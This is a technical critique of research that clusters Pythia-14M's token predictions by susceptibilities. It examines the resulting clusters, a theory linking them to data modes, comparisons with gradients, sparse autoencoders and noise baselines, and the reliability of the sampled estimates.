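They sort most of the clusters into five categories:

| Category | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Grammar | Relative pronouns such as `which` and `who`; `by` after a past participle |
| Mathematics | Exponents after `**`; the dollar signs that enclose formulas in LaTeX |
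| Code | Braces that open a block; `://` in web addresses |
| Formatting | Indentation by eight spaces; blank lines between paragraphs |
| Fixed phrases | `States` after `United`; `you` after `Thank` |

Most of these patterns depend on the few tokens just before the prediction. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that even their most abstract examples are "still quite low-level", as one would expect from a model with 14 million weights.

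The list also depends heavily on the choice of texts. The descriptions of about 120 clusters, nearly a quarter of the total, mention the machine-generated mathematics problems, although these supplied only one token in thirteen. At least eight clusters are pieces of internal Enron email addresses, such as `HOU` and `ECT`. Two more are parts of `DSP16`, a function name in some of the code, and could come from a handful of files. These may be real regularities that the model has learned, but the number of clusters on a topic mostly reflects how repetitive the sampled texts are.

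Several clusters have nearly the same description. The article `an` has three clusters, and so does the opening bracket after a function name in mathematics problems. Two clusters contain the `d` in `F.2d` and `F.3d`, abbreviations for volumes of American court decisions. The clusters in each set might differ in a way that the descriptions miss, or the algorithm might have split one group into several clusters. If it did, there are fewer than 510 distinct patterns.

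### Clusters with one next token

A cluster in which every next token is the same could be less interesting than it looks, since sorting predictions by next token would already group its members. Gordon and colleagues do not give the total number of such clusters. Their full list has 36 clusters in the category of fixed phrases, where the end of the context is also nearly constant. A separate table of examples has four more that are in other categories in the list, including `as` after `such`, which brings the count to 40, or about 8% of all clusters.

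Many other clusters have a single next token but more varied contexts. Judging by the descriptions of the first fifty clusters listed, roughly half of all clusters may be like this, including those for `of`, `**` and the hyphen. The typical cluster contains very few different next tokens. The average entropy of the next tokens within a cluster is 1.23, which is the entropy of an even mix of 3.4 tokens if measured with natural logarithms, or 2.3 tokens if measured in bits.

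These clusters can still be informative if they separate different uses of a token. For example, `be` has one cluster for uses after `to` and others for uses after modal verbs such as `may`. The three clusters for `an` are harder to justify, because nobody has said what distinguishes them.

### One symbol in several clusters

The asterisk is the clearest example of a symbol that the clusters divide by use. Besides the multiplication and emphasis clusters described earlier, the full list has two further clusters for multiplication and one for the asterisks that programmers put at the start of comment lines. Gordon and colleagues give several other examples:

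| Symbol | Use in one cluster | Use in another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `(` | Before a function's argument, as in `f(x)` | Before an option in a multiple-choice question, as in `(a)` |
| `.` | Decimal point | End of a sentence, after a variable name |
| `$` | Start of a formula | End of a formula |
| `/` | Between the parts of a date | Between the parts of a web address |
| `00` | Minutes in a time | A byte in hexadecimal code, after `0x` |

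They conclude that the model handles the two uses of each symbol by different mechanisms. But some of the examples have a simpler explanation. Pythia's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the token that follows it. A space normally comes before `(a)` but not before the bracket in `f(x)`, so the two brackets are probably different tokens, and the same may be true of many opening and closing dollar signs. The decimal point and the full stop are a better test, since neither has a space before it. But their contexts come from different kinds of text, the decimal points mainly from scientific papers and the full stops from mathematics problems.

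One further example in the paper seems to be a mistake. Gordon and colleagues present cluster 224 as the slash in fractions, but in their full list they describe it as the digits after the slash.

The clustering both splits and groups quotation marks. Two clusters contain opening quotation marks and five contain closing ones. One of the closing clusters combines several tokens, including a plain quotation mark and quotation marks joined to a comma or a full stop. A person sorting these tokens by function would also group them together. Another cluster, elsewhere in the UMAP plot, consists mostly of quotation marks in code and HTML.

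### Several symbols in one cluster

Clusters that group different tokens are stronger evidence that the clustering follows function, because spelling can't explain the grouping. One cluster consists of the variable names `h`, `u`, `y`, `o` and `w` after a multiplication sign. Another contains `will`, `must`, `should` and `would` after the subject of a sentence. Comparison words such as `smaller` and `greater` share a cluster when they follow `is` in a mathematics problem, and `However`, `Thus` and `Therefore` share another when they start a sentence.

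Gordon and colleagues interpret this as abstraction, meaning that the model responds to the category "variable" rather than to a particular letter. The full list supports only a weaker version of this claim. After a multiplication sign, `s` and `t` share a separate cluster, and `z` has another. These letters have the same role as `h` and `u`, so the clusters depend on both the letter and its role.

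The modal verbs show a similar pattern. In the full list, the cluster with `will` and `must` also includes the verb `is`. Another cluster contains `can` and `could`, and a separate one contains `will` in descriptions of research projects, where it is very common. These groups are narrower than the grammatical category of modal verbs, and the boundaries between them seem to depend on the subject and style of the text.

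The tokens in these groups also share more than their role. The variable names all follow the same symbol in the same kind of generated problem, and the model's loss may be similar for each letter. One could test whether the role itself matters by comparing variable names with ordinary letters that have similar losses and the same preceding token, to see whether they still fall into different clusters.

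### Linked clusters

Some clusters contain successive parts of a larger structure. Web pages, for example, use HTML, a notation in which paired tags surround a piece of text. A link to a help page might look like this:

`<a href="help.html">Help</a>`

To predict the final `a`, the model has to take account of the `a` at the beginning. Gordon and colleagues found clusters for nearly every part of such an expression:

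| Part of the expression | Number of clusters |
| --- | --- |
| `<` at the start of a tag | 4 |
| Tag names such as `a`, `div` and `li` | 3 |
| `href` and `class`, which introduce further information | 2, one for each |
| `="` after those words | 1 |
| `>`, alone or with other characters, at the end of the opening tag | 3 |
| `</` at the start of the closing tag | 2 |
| The name inside the closing tag | 1 |
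| `>` at the end of the closing tag | 3, two of which also contain ends of opening tags |

Gordon and colleagues call these *linked clusters*. One cluster is linked to another if members of the second often have a member of the first earlier in their context. The text between the tags, such as `Help`, does not seem to have its own clusters, and they note that the same is true of code blocks, where the clusters cover braces and levels of indentation. They describe similar sequences in mathematics problems, which typically start with `Let` or `Suppose`, define some variables, and then give an instruction such as `Calculate`.

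Gordon and colleagues do not explain how they identified the links or report how often members of one cluster precede members of another. Counting would be easy but would show only the order of the text. HTML always has its parts in this order, so any method that separates the parts will produce the same chain. To find out whether the model uses the opening tag to predict the closing one, researchers would have to intervene on the model, for example by disabling the components that respond most to opening tags and measuring the loss on closing tags.

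### How the clusters got their labels

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the descriptions of the clusters, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them by hand. In their summary they count 510 interpretable clusters, but in the full list one cluster is marked "Not clear" and another has no description. A few other descriptions are so broad that almost any token would fit, such as the one for prepositions in mathematics and code "and a range of other tokens".

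The main text reports a check of 30 randomly selected clusters, most of which had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. The appendix shows something a little different: 30 random members from each of twelve clusters. Gordon and colleagues selected some of the twelve at random, but chose others for their varied tokens or as good examples of meaning or grammar. They marked each member as fitting the theme, not fitting it or uncertain. The results for ten of the clusters were:

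| Theme | Size | Fit | Uncertain | Don't fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `be` after `to` | 330 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| `>` at the end of an HTML tag | 183 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| `(` before a multiple-choice option | 201 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Names in HTML tags, or citations | 204 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Dashes | 60 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Emphasis markers and underscores | 71 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Months and seasons | 312 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
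| Variable names | 1,737 | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| `people` and similar nouns | 261 | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Capital letters, often in names | 5,122 | 15 | 3 | 12 |

Seven of the twelve clusters score above 90%, including all the randomly selected ones. These scores exclude uncertain members, and if those count as misses, only four clusters remain above 90%. The two largest clusters in the table are among those that fit their themes worst.

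The themes in this check are also sometimes broader than the labels in the full list. For example, four of the thirty sampled members in the cluster for names in closing HTML tags are the letter `b` in citation keys such as `@b18`. They count as correct only because the theme includes citations. With the original label, 24 of the 30 would fit. The label for the emphasis-marker cluster mentions only underscores, but many of the cluster's sampled members seem to be asterisks. The broader theme makes this cluster look better, since both symbols mark emphasis.

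The check shows that many clusters are fairly consistent, but not how complete they are, because nobody counted how many tokens outside a cluster fit its theme equally well. It also lacks a baseline. If a language model were asked to label random tokens that follow `to`, its label would probably fit most of them too. Two other comparisons are more informative. About half of the clusters match features found by sparse autoencoders, and replacing the posterior with plain Gaussian noise yields fewer clusters.

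### Why clusters might form: modes

Gordon and colleagues also offer a theory of why predictions cluster. They compare the method to spectroscopy, which works out a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. A molecule absorbs strongly at certain frequencies because it has *normal modes*, characteristic ways of vibrating. They propose that the equivalents for a language model are the modes of the data mentioned earlier, which link contexts to continuations. Chen and Murfet developed this idea in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025).

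A table of the true next-token probabilities has one column for every possible context and one row for every possible next token. A singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of modes, just as PCA splits a response matrix. Each mode has a number for each context, a number for each next token, and a singular value that gives the mode's size. The decomposition also accounts for how common each context is.

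Gordon and colleagues work through an example with full stops. After a full stop, a text may continue with a capitalized word or with a new line. Suppose there are only three contexts, all ending in a full stop and all equally common. The first always continues with a capitalized word, the second always with a new line, and the third with either:

| Next token | Context C | Context N | Context E |
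| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalized word | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| New line | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Because each context has probability 1/3, we divide the table by √3. Multiplying the result by its transpose gives a 2-by-2 matrix with 5/12 on the diagonal and 1/12 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/3, and the singular values are their square roots, 0.707 and 0.577.

The larger singular value belongs to a *uniform mode*, which gives all three contexts the same number and both continuations the same number. This mode represents what the contexts have in common, which is that a capitalized word or new line comes next. The smaller one belongs to a *contrast mode*, which gives positive numbers to capitalized words and context C, and negative numbers to new lines and context N. Context E gets zero because it doesn't indicate which continuation to expect. Gordon and colleagues show that this is true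 whatever the two probabilities in context E are, as long as neither is zero.

### From modes to susceptibilities

To connect modes to a single prediction, Gordon and colleagues define its *propensities*. The propensity s_αβ is the number that mode α gives to the context multiplied by the number that mode β gives to the next token. It depends only on the text, not on the model. They do not list the propensities for the full-stop example, but these follow from the modes. Writing 1 for the uniform mode and 2 for the contrast mode:

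| Token in context | s₁₁ | s₁₂ | s₂₁ | s₂₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalized word after C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| New line after N | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Capitalized word after E | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| New line after E | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The loss on a single token can be written as a combination of losses on these mode pairs, with the propensities as weights. Covariances are linear, so the same is true of susceptibilities:

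χ(xy) = Σ s_αβ(xy)·χ_αβ − χ̄

The sum runs over all pairs of modes. The vector χ_αβ has one entry per component, doesn't depend on the token, and describes how the model responds to a pair of modes. The vector χ̄ is the same for every token and makes the average susceptibility zero.

This may explain why tokens cluster. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their propensities should be similar, and the formula then gives them similar susceptibility vectors. The formula also suggests that a model will fail to separate two predictions if they differ only in a mode that no component responds to, because that difference adds nothing to the sum. In a model that hadn't learned the contrast between capitalized words and new lines, the two would cluster together. Pythia-14M evidently has learned it, because there are several clusters of capitalized words after a full stop and a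 separate cluster of new lines after a full stop.

### How much the theory explains

The formula is only a change of coordinates. Expanding the loss in any other complete set of patterns would give an equally valid sum, though with a more complicated χ̄. So the existence of clusters can't confirm that modes are the right description. They are the right description only if training builds structure in the model that responds to modes in particular.

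The step from similar reasons to similar vectors also needs an assumption. If one includes every mode, the lists of propensities for any two different tokens in context are at right angles, even for two capitalized words after slightly different contexts. Gordon and colleagues therefore compare only the modes with the largest singular values. But the smaller modes are still in the sum, so two susceptibility vectors will be close only if the model hardly responds to the modes in which the tokens differ. This is plausible for a small model, but it is an assumption about the model, and Gordon and colleagues present the similarity as depending only on the text.

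The explanation is useful only if the propensities are also *sparse*, meaning that only a few modes account for each prediction. Gordon and colleagues list three conditions: the context fits few patterns, the continuation fits few patterns, and the matching pairs, such as s₁₁ and s₂₂, outweigh the mixed ones, such as s₁₂. They describe a cluster as a set of tokens with a large propensity for one matching pair, to which the model responds strongly.

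The paper's own example does not fit this description well. The capitalized word after C and the new line after N have identical values for both matching pairs and differ only in the mixed pairs. If the model responded only to matching pairs, these two predictions would have the same susceptibility vector, yet the clusters in Pythia-14M separate them. The problem is not limited to full stops. Each propensity is a product of a number for the context and a number for the token, so s₁₁·s₂₂ always equals s₁₂·s₂₁. If a prediction has sizeable values for two matching pairs, the mixed pairs can't both be small. The condition can hold only when a single mode accounts for almost the whole prediction, as it might for `States` after `United`. The theory would then be a reasonable account of fixed phrases, which are a small part of the list, but a less certain account of everything else.

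The theory is hard to test directly because nobody can compute the modes of real text. A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token contexts, and most long contexts occur only once, so their next-token probabilities are unknown. A partial test is possible for very short contexts. According to Gordon and colleagues, Chen and Murfet computed such modes from the Pile and found patterns involving punctuation, infinitives and new lines. One could compute the propensities of the 780,000 tokens for these modes and check whether members of a cluster have more similar values than other tokens with the same next symbol. Gordon and colleagues report no such comparison, so the link between clusters and modes remains a hypothesis.

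Even if the theory is right, the model may make predictions in the same cluster for different reasons. The formula compresses a very long list of propensities into 32 numbers, or 31 independent ones after subtracting the row mean, so many different lists must produce the same vector, and predictions with little in common can end up close together by accident. This may be why the letter `b` in citation keys was grouped with the names in HTML tags, although both follow punctuation in heavily formatted text and the model could be handling them similarly. Measuring more components would help distinguish such cases, but it has not so far produced more clusters. Gordon and colleagues found fewer in every larger Pythia model they tried.

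## What the clusters add to gradients, activations and sparse autoencoders

Gradients and activations also give each token in context a list of numbers, which a clustering algorithm can use to group the tokens. They take far less computation than susceptibilities. A forward pass through the network gives the activations and a backward pass then gives the gradients, whereas susceptibilities took hundreds of thousands of sampling steps even for Pythia-14M. The clusters in the previous section would justify the extra computation if they contained distinctions that gradients and activations don't show.

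### Grouping by gradients and by activations

The gradient of a token's loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If the gradients of two tokens point the same way, a small training step that improves one prediction also improves the other. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suggested that networks learn many separate skills, which they called quanta, and looked for them by grouping tokens with similar gradients.

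According to Gordon and colleagues, Michaud and colleagues made each token's gradient a row of a matrix and then applied spectral clustering, which groups items using the leading eigenvectors of a table of their similarities. They reported that most clusters involve predicting the same token. One exception was a cluster of line breaks in text with lines of limited length, and Pythia-14M has a similar susceptibility cluster. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) started from gradient clusters and searched for the parts of the model behind each one.

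Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped words with similar activations in BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. They found 1,000 clusters and published labels for 183 of them.

When a model like Pythia predicts the next token y, its activations depend only on the preceding text x. If two different tokens follow the same text, the activations are identical, but the gradients differ because they also depend on y.

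### Covariances between token losses

Two more recent methods, both developed partly at Timaeus, use the localized posterior but don't need components. They ask whether the losses on two tokens, i and j, rise and fall together as the weights vary:

K(i, j) = Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative of this covariance, the Bayesian influence function, to estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses the covariance itself to measure similarity. Both papers often divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives a correlation and keeps tokens with highly variable losses from dominating.

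In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between `She` and its French translation `elle`, between `3` and `three`, and between `objectives` and `goals`. The examples are selected, but sorting by next token could not have paired them, because the tokens differ.

Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. They expected tasks that use separate parts of a network to have uncorrelated losses. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and a UMAP plot of 10,000 problems showed one large group for each operation. A small third group contained the trivial divisions of zero. However, the two operations used different input symbols, so sorting the problems by symbol would have separated them perfectly.

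Their second test used Inception-v1, an image classifier, and 10,000 photographs. Similar kinds of object ended up near each other in the plot, broadly following the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Animals were mostly separate from artefacts, and dogs, birds and insects each had their own region. Adam and colleagues removed links between photographs with the same label before making the plot, so the arrangement can't come merely from shared labels. The same precaution would be useful for tokens.

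### Why gradients and susceptibilities can disagree

Kreer and colleagues show how the covariance relates to gradients. They assume that the trained weights are at a minimum and that the posterior is roughly a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Writing g_i for the gradient of a token's loss and H_i for its matrix of curvatures, the main terms are

K(i, j) ≈ g_iᵀ Σ g_j + ½·tr(H_i Σ H_j Σ)

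The first term dominates when the posterior is narrow. It is a gradient similarity that gives less weight to high-curvature directions, whereas plain gradient similarity, g_i·g_j, weights all directions equally. A direction of curvature μ gets the weight 1/(nβμ + γ). With the Pythia-14M settings, nβ = 3 and γ = 300, a direction of curvature 900 gets a tenth of the weight of a flat one.

Gordon and colleagues remark that clustering by gradients and clustering by susceptibilities would be formally related if the loss landscape had no degenerate directions. But related methods can still produce different groups, and the following argument for why these two might is not from the papers.

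The average loss L is the average of ℓ_j over the training data, so the covariance of L with ℓ_i is the average of K(i, j) over all tokens j. Within a component's own draws, the susceptibility to token i is therefore minus this average, plus a constant that is the same for every token. Averaging the gradient term gives g_iᵀ Σ ḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient. At a minimum, ḡ is zero, so this term disappears. The curvature term remains, which agrees with the formula derived earlier for susceptibilities. Gradient clustering and susceptibility clustering therefore use different parts of the same covariance.

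These parts can sort tokens very differently. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow a context, and a weight v adds directly to the score of A. If the model gives A probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to v is −(1 − p) when A comes next and p when B does. The curvature is p(1 − p) in both cases.

| Probability of A | Next token | Slope | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | A | −0.5 | 0.25 |
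| 0.5 | B | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | A | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | B | +0.9 | 0.09 |

The direction of the slope groups the two As together and the two Bs together, while the curvature groups tokens that share a context. The curvature still groups tokens by context with a full vocabulary, as long as the weights affect the scores linearly, because it then doesn't depend on which token came next.

In a real transformer, most weights affect the scores nonlinearly, which adds curvature that does depend on the next token. The slopes also matter if the model is not exactly at a minimum. Susceptibilities can therefore still separate A from B, and many of the clusters in Pythia-14M have a single next token. Still, the example gives a reason why gradient clusters would be tied even more closely to the next token. One could test this by also recording the losses on tokens that could have come next but didn't.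 Each forward pass already gives every token a probability, so this would need little extra computation.

### Gradients did better in one test on Pythia-14M

Kreer and colleagues compared gradients directly with posterior covariances, though on a different task from clustering. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. They then used each method to predict how the choice of sequences would affect the losses on 256 other sequences, and scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

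| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC, which weights gradients by an approximate inverse curvature | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Posterior covariance | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The posterior covariance did worst, even with the best sampler settings from a wide search. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling language models. They also sampled only the attention weights, which may have left out some of the effect of fine-tuning. On a small image classifier, the posterior covariance did about as well as EK-FAC, and both beat plain gradient similarity.

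The result is a reason not to assume that sampling improves on gradients in this model, although the scores vary widely and a method that predicts retraining poorly could still produce good clusters. If the theory is right, gradient similarity is the main term in the posterior covariance, so an accurate estimate of the covariance should keep most of the information in the gradient similarity.

### Half the clusters match a sparse autoencoder feature

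A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of directions, or *features*, chosen from a large set. Researchers use these features to find patterns that nobody named in advance. Susceptibility clustering has the same aim, so Gordon and colleagues checked whether their clusters correspond to features. Pythia-14M had no ready-made SAEs, so they used those that Lan and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features for each of three middle layers.

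The matching works as follows:

1. Take up to 30 members of a cluster, each with a window of about 60 tokens around it.
2. Run Pythia-70M on each window and record how active the features are at every position.
3. Count a feature as active on a member if its activation there is at least 0.1 and reaches the feature's 90th percentile for the window.
4. Rank the features by their average activation on the members, and accept the first that is active on at least 80% of them.

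By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a match. For each match, they also measured how often the feature was active on tokens from 20 other clusters. Almost all of the matched features were active on fewer than 5% of those tokens. For example, one feature was active on 90% of the sampled `True` and `False` answers to mathematics problems, but on 0.2% of tokens from other clusters.

Two very different methods have evidently picked out many of the same tokens, but it is less clear that they do so for the same reason. The susceptibilities concern the *prediction* of a token, but the rule uses activations at the token's own position, after Pythia-70M has read it. A feature that detects the word `on` will be active whenever the model reads `on`, whether or not the model expected it. The comparison would be fairer if the rule used activations at the position just before the token, where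 the model makes the prediction.

This matters most for clusters with one next token. Judging by the descriptions of clusters 51 to 140, about two thirds of those with a single next token have a match, compared with about one in ten of those with several. The cluster of variable names `h`, `u`, `y`, `o` and `w`, one of the best examples of a cluster that groups different symbols, has no match. So the matches are concentrated in clusters that could be matched by detecting a particular token.

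The comparison with 20 other clusters doesn't rule this out, because most other clusters contain different tokens. A feature that responds to every opening bracket would match a cluster of brackets after function names and still be inactive on most tokens in the other clusters. A stricter check would use the same next token in other contexts. The published list has signs of this problem. One feature matches both a cluster of four-space indents and a cluster of eight-space indents, and another matches three separate clusters of `and`. These features don't reproduce the distinctions the clustering made.

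The unmatched clusters aren't necessarily wrong, either. The rule requires one feature to be active on nearly all the members, but a cluster of several words might correspond to several features. Gordon and colleagues don't expect a one-to-one match, because a token usually activates more than one feature but they assign it to a single cluster.

The match rate also covers only one direction, from clusters to SAE features. The three SAEs have 98,304 features in total, and at most 259 of these match a cluster. Many of the rest may be duplicates or hardly ever active, but some could represent patterns that the clustering misses. Gordon and colleagues cite work that found SAE features for grammatical concepts such as plural and past tense across several languages, which are more abstract than anything in their own list. Susceptibilities may have the advantage of needing less data. The 510 clusters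 came from 780,000 tokens in context, while one well-known set of SAEs was trained on 8 billion data points. But sampling needs far more computation per token, so using less data doesn't mean using less computation overall.

### Low correlation with ablation does not mean different clusters

Ablating a head and measuring the change in a token's loss also takes little compute. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between these changes and susceptibilities in the two-layer model.

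The two are likely to differ because ablation is one large change in a fixed direction, while the sampler makes many small changes in random directions and avoids those that raise the average loss. Baker and colleagues also cite evidence that later layers of a network partly make up for an ablated component. Some researchers suspect that this *self-repair* arises only because ablation puts the network into states it never encounters in normal use. If so, small changes to the weights should cause less self-repair.

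However, a low correlation for each head does not imply that ablation would give different clusters. Suppose four equally large groups of tokens have average susceptibilities of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and average ablation effects of 1, −2, 2 and −1. The correlation between these averages is zero, but either measure can separate all four groups.

The same algorithm could group tokens by their ablation effects, using a list for each token with one loss change per head. This would require only one extra forward pass per head for each text, and no sampling. Baker and colleagues report correlations but not such a clustering, so their result doesn't show whether ablation could recover the same groups.

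### Replacing the posterior with Gaussian noise

Susceptibilities are supposed to reflect the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If random changes to the weights gave the same clusters, the clusters would not depend on that shape. Gordon and colleagues tested this on Pythia-14M by setting nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampler. The spring and the noise remain, so the weights follow a normal distribution around their trained values, with equal variance in every direction. They kept the rest of the analysis the same.

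| | Localized posterior | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Largest possible share of tokens in a cluster | 64% | 21% |
| Average entropy of next tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

The shares in the third row follow from the number and average size of the clusters. Using the noise also loses some of the most convincing distinctions. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer form separate groups. For HTML, there is one cluster of `</`, which starts a closing tag, and none of `<` at the start of an opening tag, whereas the posterior gave two and four, respectively.

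The loss term clearly affects the clusters, and the strongest sign that it improves them is that the split between quotation marks disappears without it. The summary numbers are harder to interpret. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality. Higher entropy means more varied tokens, but a random set of tokens would have the highest entropy. Larger clusters also tend to include more kinds of token, so the differences in size and entropy aren't independent evidence. And 288 clusters is still a lot for a method that ignores the shape of the loss when it picks weights.

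The noise may also have been too strong. If preconditioning doesn't alter the target distributions, the noise and the posterior have the same variance in flat directions, but in a direction of curvature 900 the noise has ten times the variance. The noise could therefore make the model much worse, which might be why the clusters are poor. Gordon and colleagues describe only one strength of noise. A fairer comparison of the clusters would use weaker noise, chosen to raise the average loss by the same amount as the posterior does.

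Strong noise could also explain why the components look more alike. If noise in all the weights does more damage, the shared part of each estimate is likely to grow. That would make the columns more similar and could raise the first principal component's share of the variance. Gordon and colleagues interpret the similarity as a lack of sensitivity to individual components. Recomputing both sets of susceptibilities without the shared part would help distinguish these explanations.

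Even a better version of this test would not compare susceptibilities with gradients, because the observable would still be the rise in average loss. At a minimum of that loss, the token gradients cancel and mainly curvature remains. Getting gradient similarity from the noise would require covariances between token losses, whose leading term, g_i·g_j/γ, is plain gradient similarity up to a constant factor. The published baseline therefore tests whether the posterior is better than noise, but it doesn't test whether susceptibilities are better than gradients.

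### A comparison on the same tokens

Gordon and colleagues, Kreer and colleagues and Adam and colleagues do not report running gradients, activations and susceptibilities for the same tokens through the same clustering algorithm. The 780,000 tokens from the Pythia-14M study would be a good basis for this, perhaps with a smaller sample to limit the computation:

| Basis for the clusters | What to record for each token in context |
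| --- | --- |
| Susceptibilities | The existing list of 32 values |
| Loss covariances | The losses over all 400 draws in which every weight varies |
| Gradients | The gradient of the loss, compressed by a random projection |
| Activations | The model's internal state just before the token |
| Ablations | The change in loss when each head is switched off |
| Token identity | The next token alone, or together with the token before it |

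The loss covariances would need no new sampling, because the susceptibility estimates already use these losses. A random projection makes it practical to store gradients for so many tokens, because it makes each list much shorter while approximately preserving the similarities between lists. Reducing all the lists to the same length would also help. Gordon and colleagues suspect that distances become noisier with more dimensions, so a method with 400 numbers per token could otherwise do worse than one with 32 just because its lists are longer.

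The last row of the table is a control that doesn't use the model. It groups tokens in context that share a next token, or that share both the next token and the one before it. Many of the published clusters depend on only the last few tokens, so the two-token version could be hard to beat. Without this control, a high score could mean only that a method has grouped matching tokens.

One useful test of the methods would take a single symbol, such as the asterisk, have people label its uses without seeing the clusters, and measure how well each method's clusters predict those labels. This would be a better score than the number of clusters, which depends on the algorithm's settings. Sorting by next token can't beat chance on this test, since the next token is always the same, but the two-token control can, because a digit before an asterisk usually means multiplication.

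Another test for abstraction would find each token's nearest neighbours that have a *different* next token, then measure how often they serve the same function as the original token. Adam and colleagues applied a similar filter to images when they removed links between photographs with the same label. The neighbours should come from the same kind of text as the original token and have similar losses, because subject matter or difficulty could otherwise produce the agreement.

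If gradients did as well as susceptibilities on both tests, there would be little reason to sample weights just to find clusters. Susceptibilities would still show which components respond to a cluster, but the size of a token's gradient within each head gives similar information. If susceptibilities did worse, the cause might be too few draws, and comparing separate chains would help check this.

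## How far the estimates can be trusted

Each susceptibility in the Pythia matrices is estimated from 400 draws, 100 from each of four chains. If the draws were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 1/√400, or 0.05. A true correlation of 0.2 between a component's loss change and a token's relative loss would then be easy to detect, but one of 0.05 could not be distinguished from noise.

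Successive draws are correlated, so the real error is larger than for independent draws. In a flat direction of the small two-layer model, 100 draws were equivalent to about 16 independent ones if the researchers recorded every step. Four chains then give an effective 64 draws and a standard error of 0.125. The chains for Pythia-14M take 55 steps between draws, but the steps are much smaller. Without preconditioning, a weight in a flat direction would keep 92% of its displacement from one draw to the next, and all 400 draws would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, for a standard error of 0.17. Preconditioning takes larger steps for weights with small gradients, so the actual error may be a good deal smaller, and it could be estimated from the recorded losses.

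### Why noisy estimates can still form tidy clusters

One might expect noise this large to scatter the tokens and blur any clusters. But all the tokens share the same draws, so their errors are related. Suppose a component's loss change had no real connection with the loss on any token. Every estimated susceptibility would then be pure error. Yet if the losses on two tokens rose and fell together over the draws, their estimates would too, and the errors would be correlated exactly as strongly as the losses. (This follows from the formula for a sample covariance and was not measured in the papers.)

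A matrix of such errors would group tokens with related losses, such as opening brackets, much as the loss kernel does. The groups would look sensible, and new chains would produce similar groups, but the entries would contain no information about which component responds to which token. This may partly explain why plain Gaussian noise still produced 288 clusters.

Interpretable clusters are weak evidence that the susceptibilities are accurate. Correlating matching columns from separate chains is a better check. If the clusters agree across chains but the columns don't, the clusters reflect how token losses vary together rather than how particular components respond.

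### Chains that are still drifting

The chains start at the trained weights and spread out from there. Until they settle, the average loss and the losses on the more fragile tokens rise together, which adds to the covariance. Suppose a component's loss change averages 0.2 in the first half of a chain and 0.4 in the second, while a token's relative loss averages 1.0 and then 1.1. Even if the two are unrelated within each half, their covariance over the whole chain is 0.005, which gives a susceptibility of −0.005.

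Ji and colleagues found this kind of drift in most of their SGLD runs on Pythia-1B. In 90.5% of 20,654 cases, the loss was higher in the second half of the 60 draws they kept after warm-up than in the first half. Averaging over only those 60 draws, rather than over every step, typically raised the LLC estimates by a factor of 1.89 but hardly changed the ranking of the components.

Other studies discard far more of each chain. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discarded the first 2,500 of 4,000 steps when estimating LLCs, and Lau and colleagues discarded the first nine-tenths of each chain in their tests on deep linear networks.

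Hitchcock and colleagues chose their settings mainly by looking at plots of the loss. Besides the warning signs described earlier, they rejected settings if the loss had large spikes or was strongly correlated from step to step. These rules are sensible, but a flat average loss doesn't guarantee that the covariances with individual tokens have settled.

### How much the data shape the draws

With the settings for the smaller Pythia models, the data constrain the sampled weights more than the spring that holds them near the trained weights only in directions where the curvature exceeds γ/nβ, which is 100. In a direction with a curvature of 10, the sampled weights spread only about 5% less widely than they would with no data.

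This doesn't make the susceptibilities meaningless. The sampler still evaluates the losses at every draw, so the covariances reflect how those losses curve. But if every direction were much flatter than 100, the formula derived earlier would reduce to

χ ≈ −tr(HH′)/(2γ²)

This compares the curvature of the average loss with the curvature of the token's relative loss, and gives all directions the same spread. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights would measure the same thing, so any advantage the posterior has over Gaussian noise must come from the steeper directions.

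Preconditioning makes this harder to work out. For each weight, it multiplies the whole drift and the noise variance by the same factor g. If g stayed fixed, neither the posterior nor the threshold of 100 would change. But g changes as the chain moves, which requires a correction term that practical versions of the sampler usually leave out.

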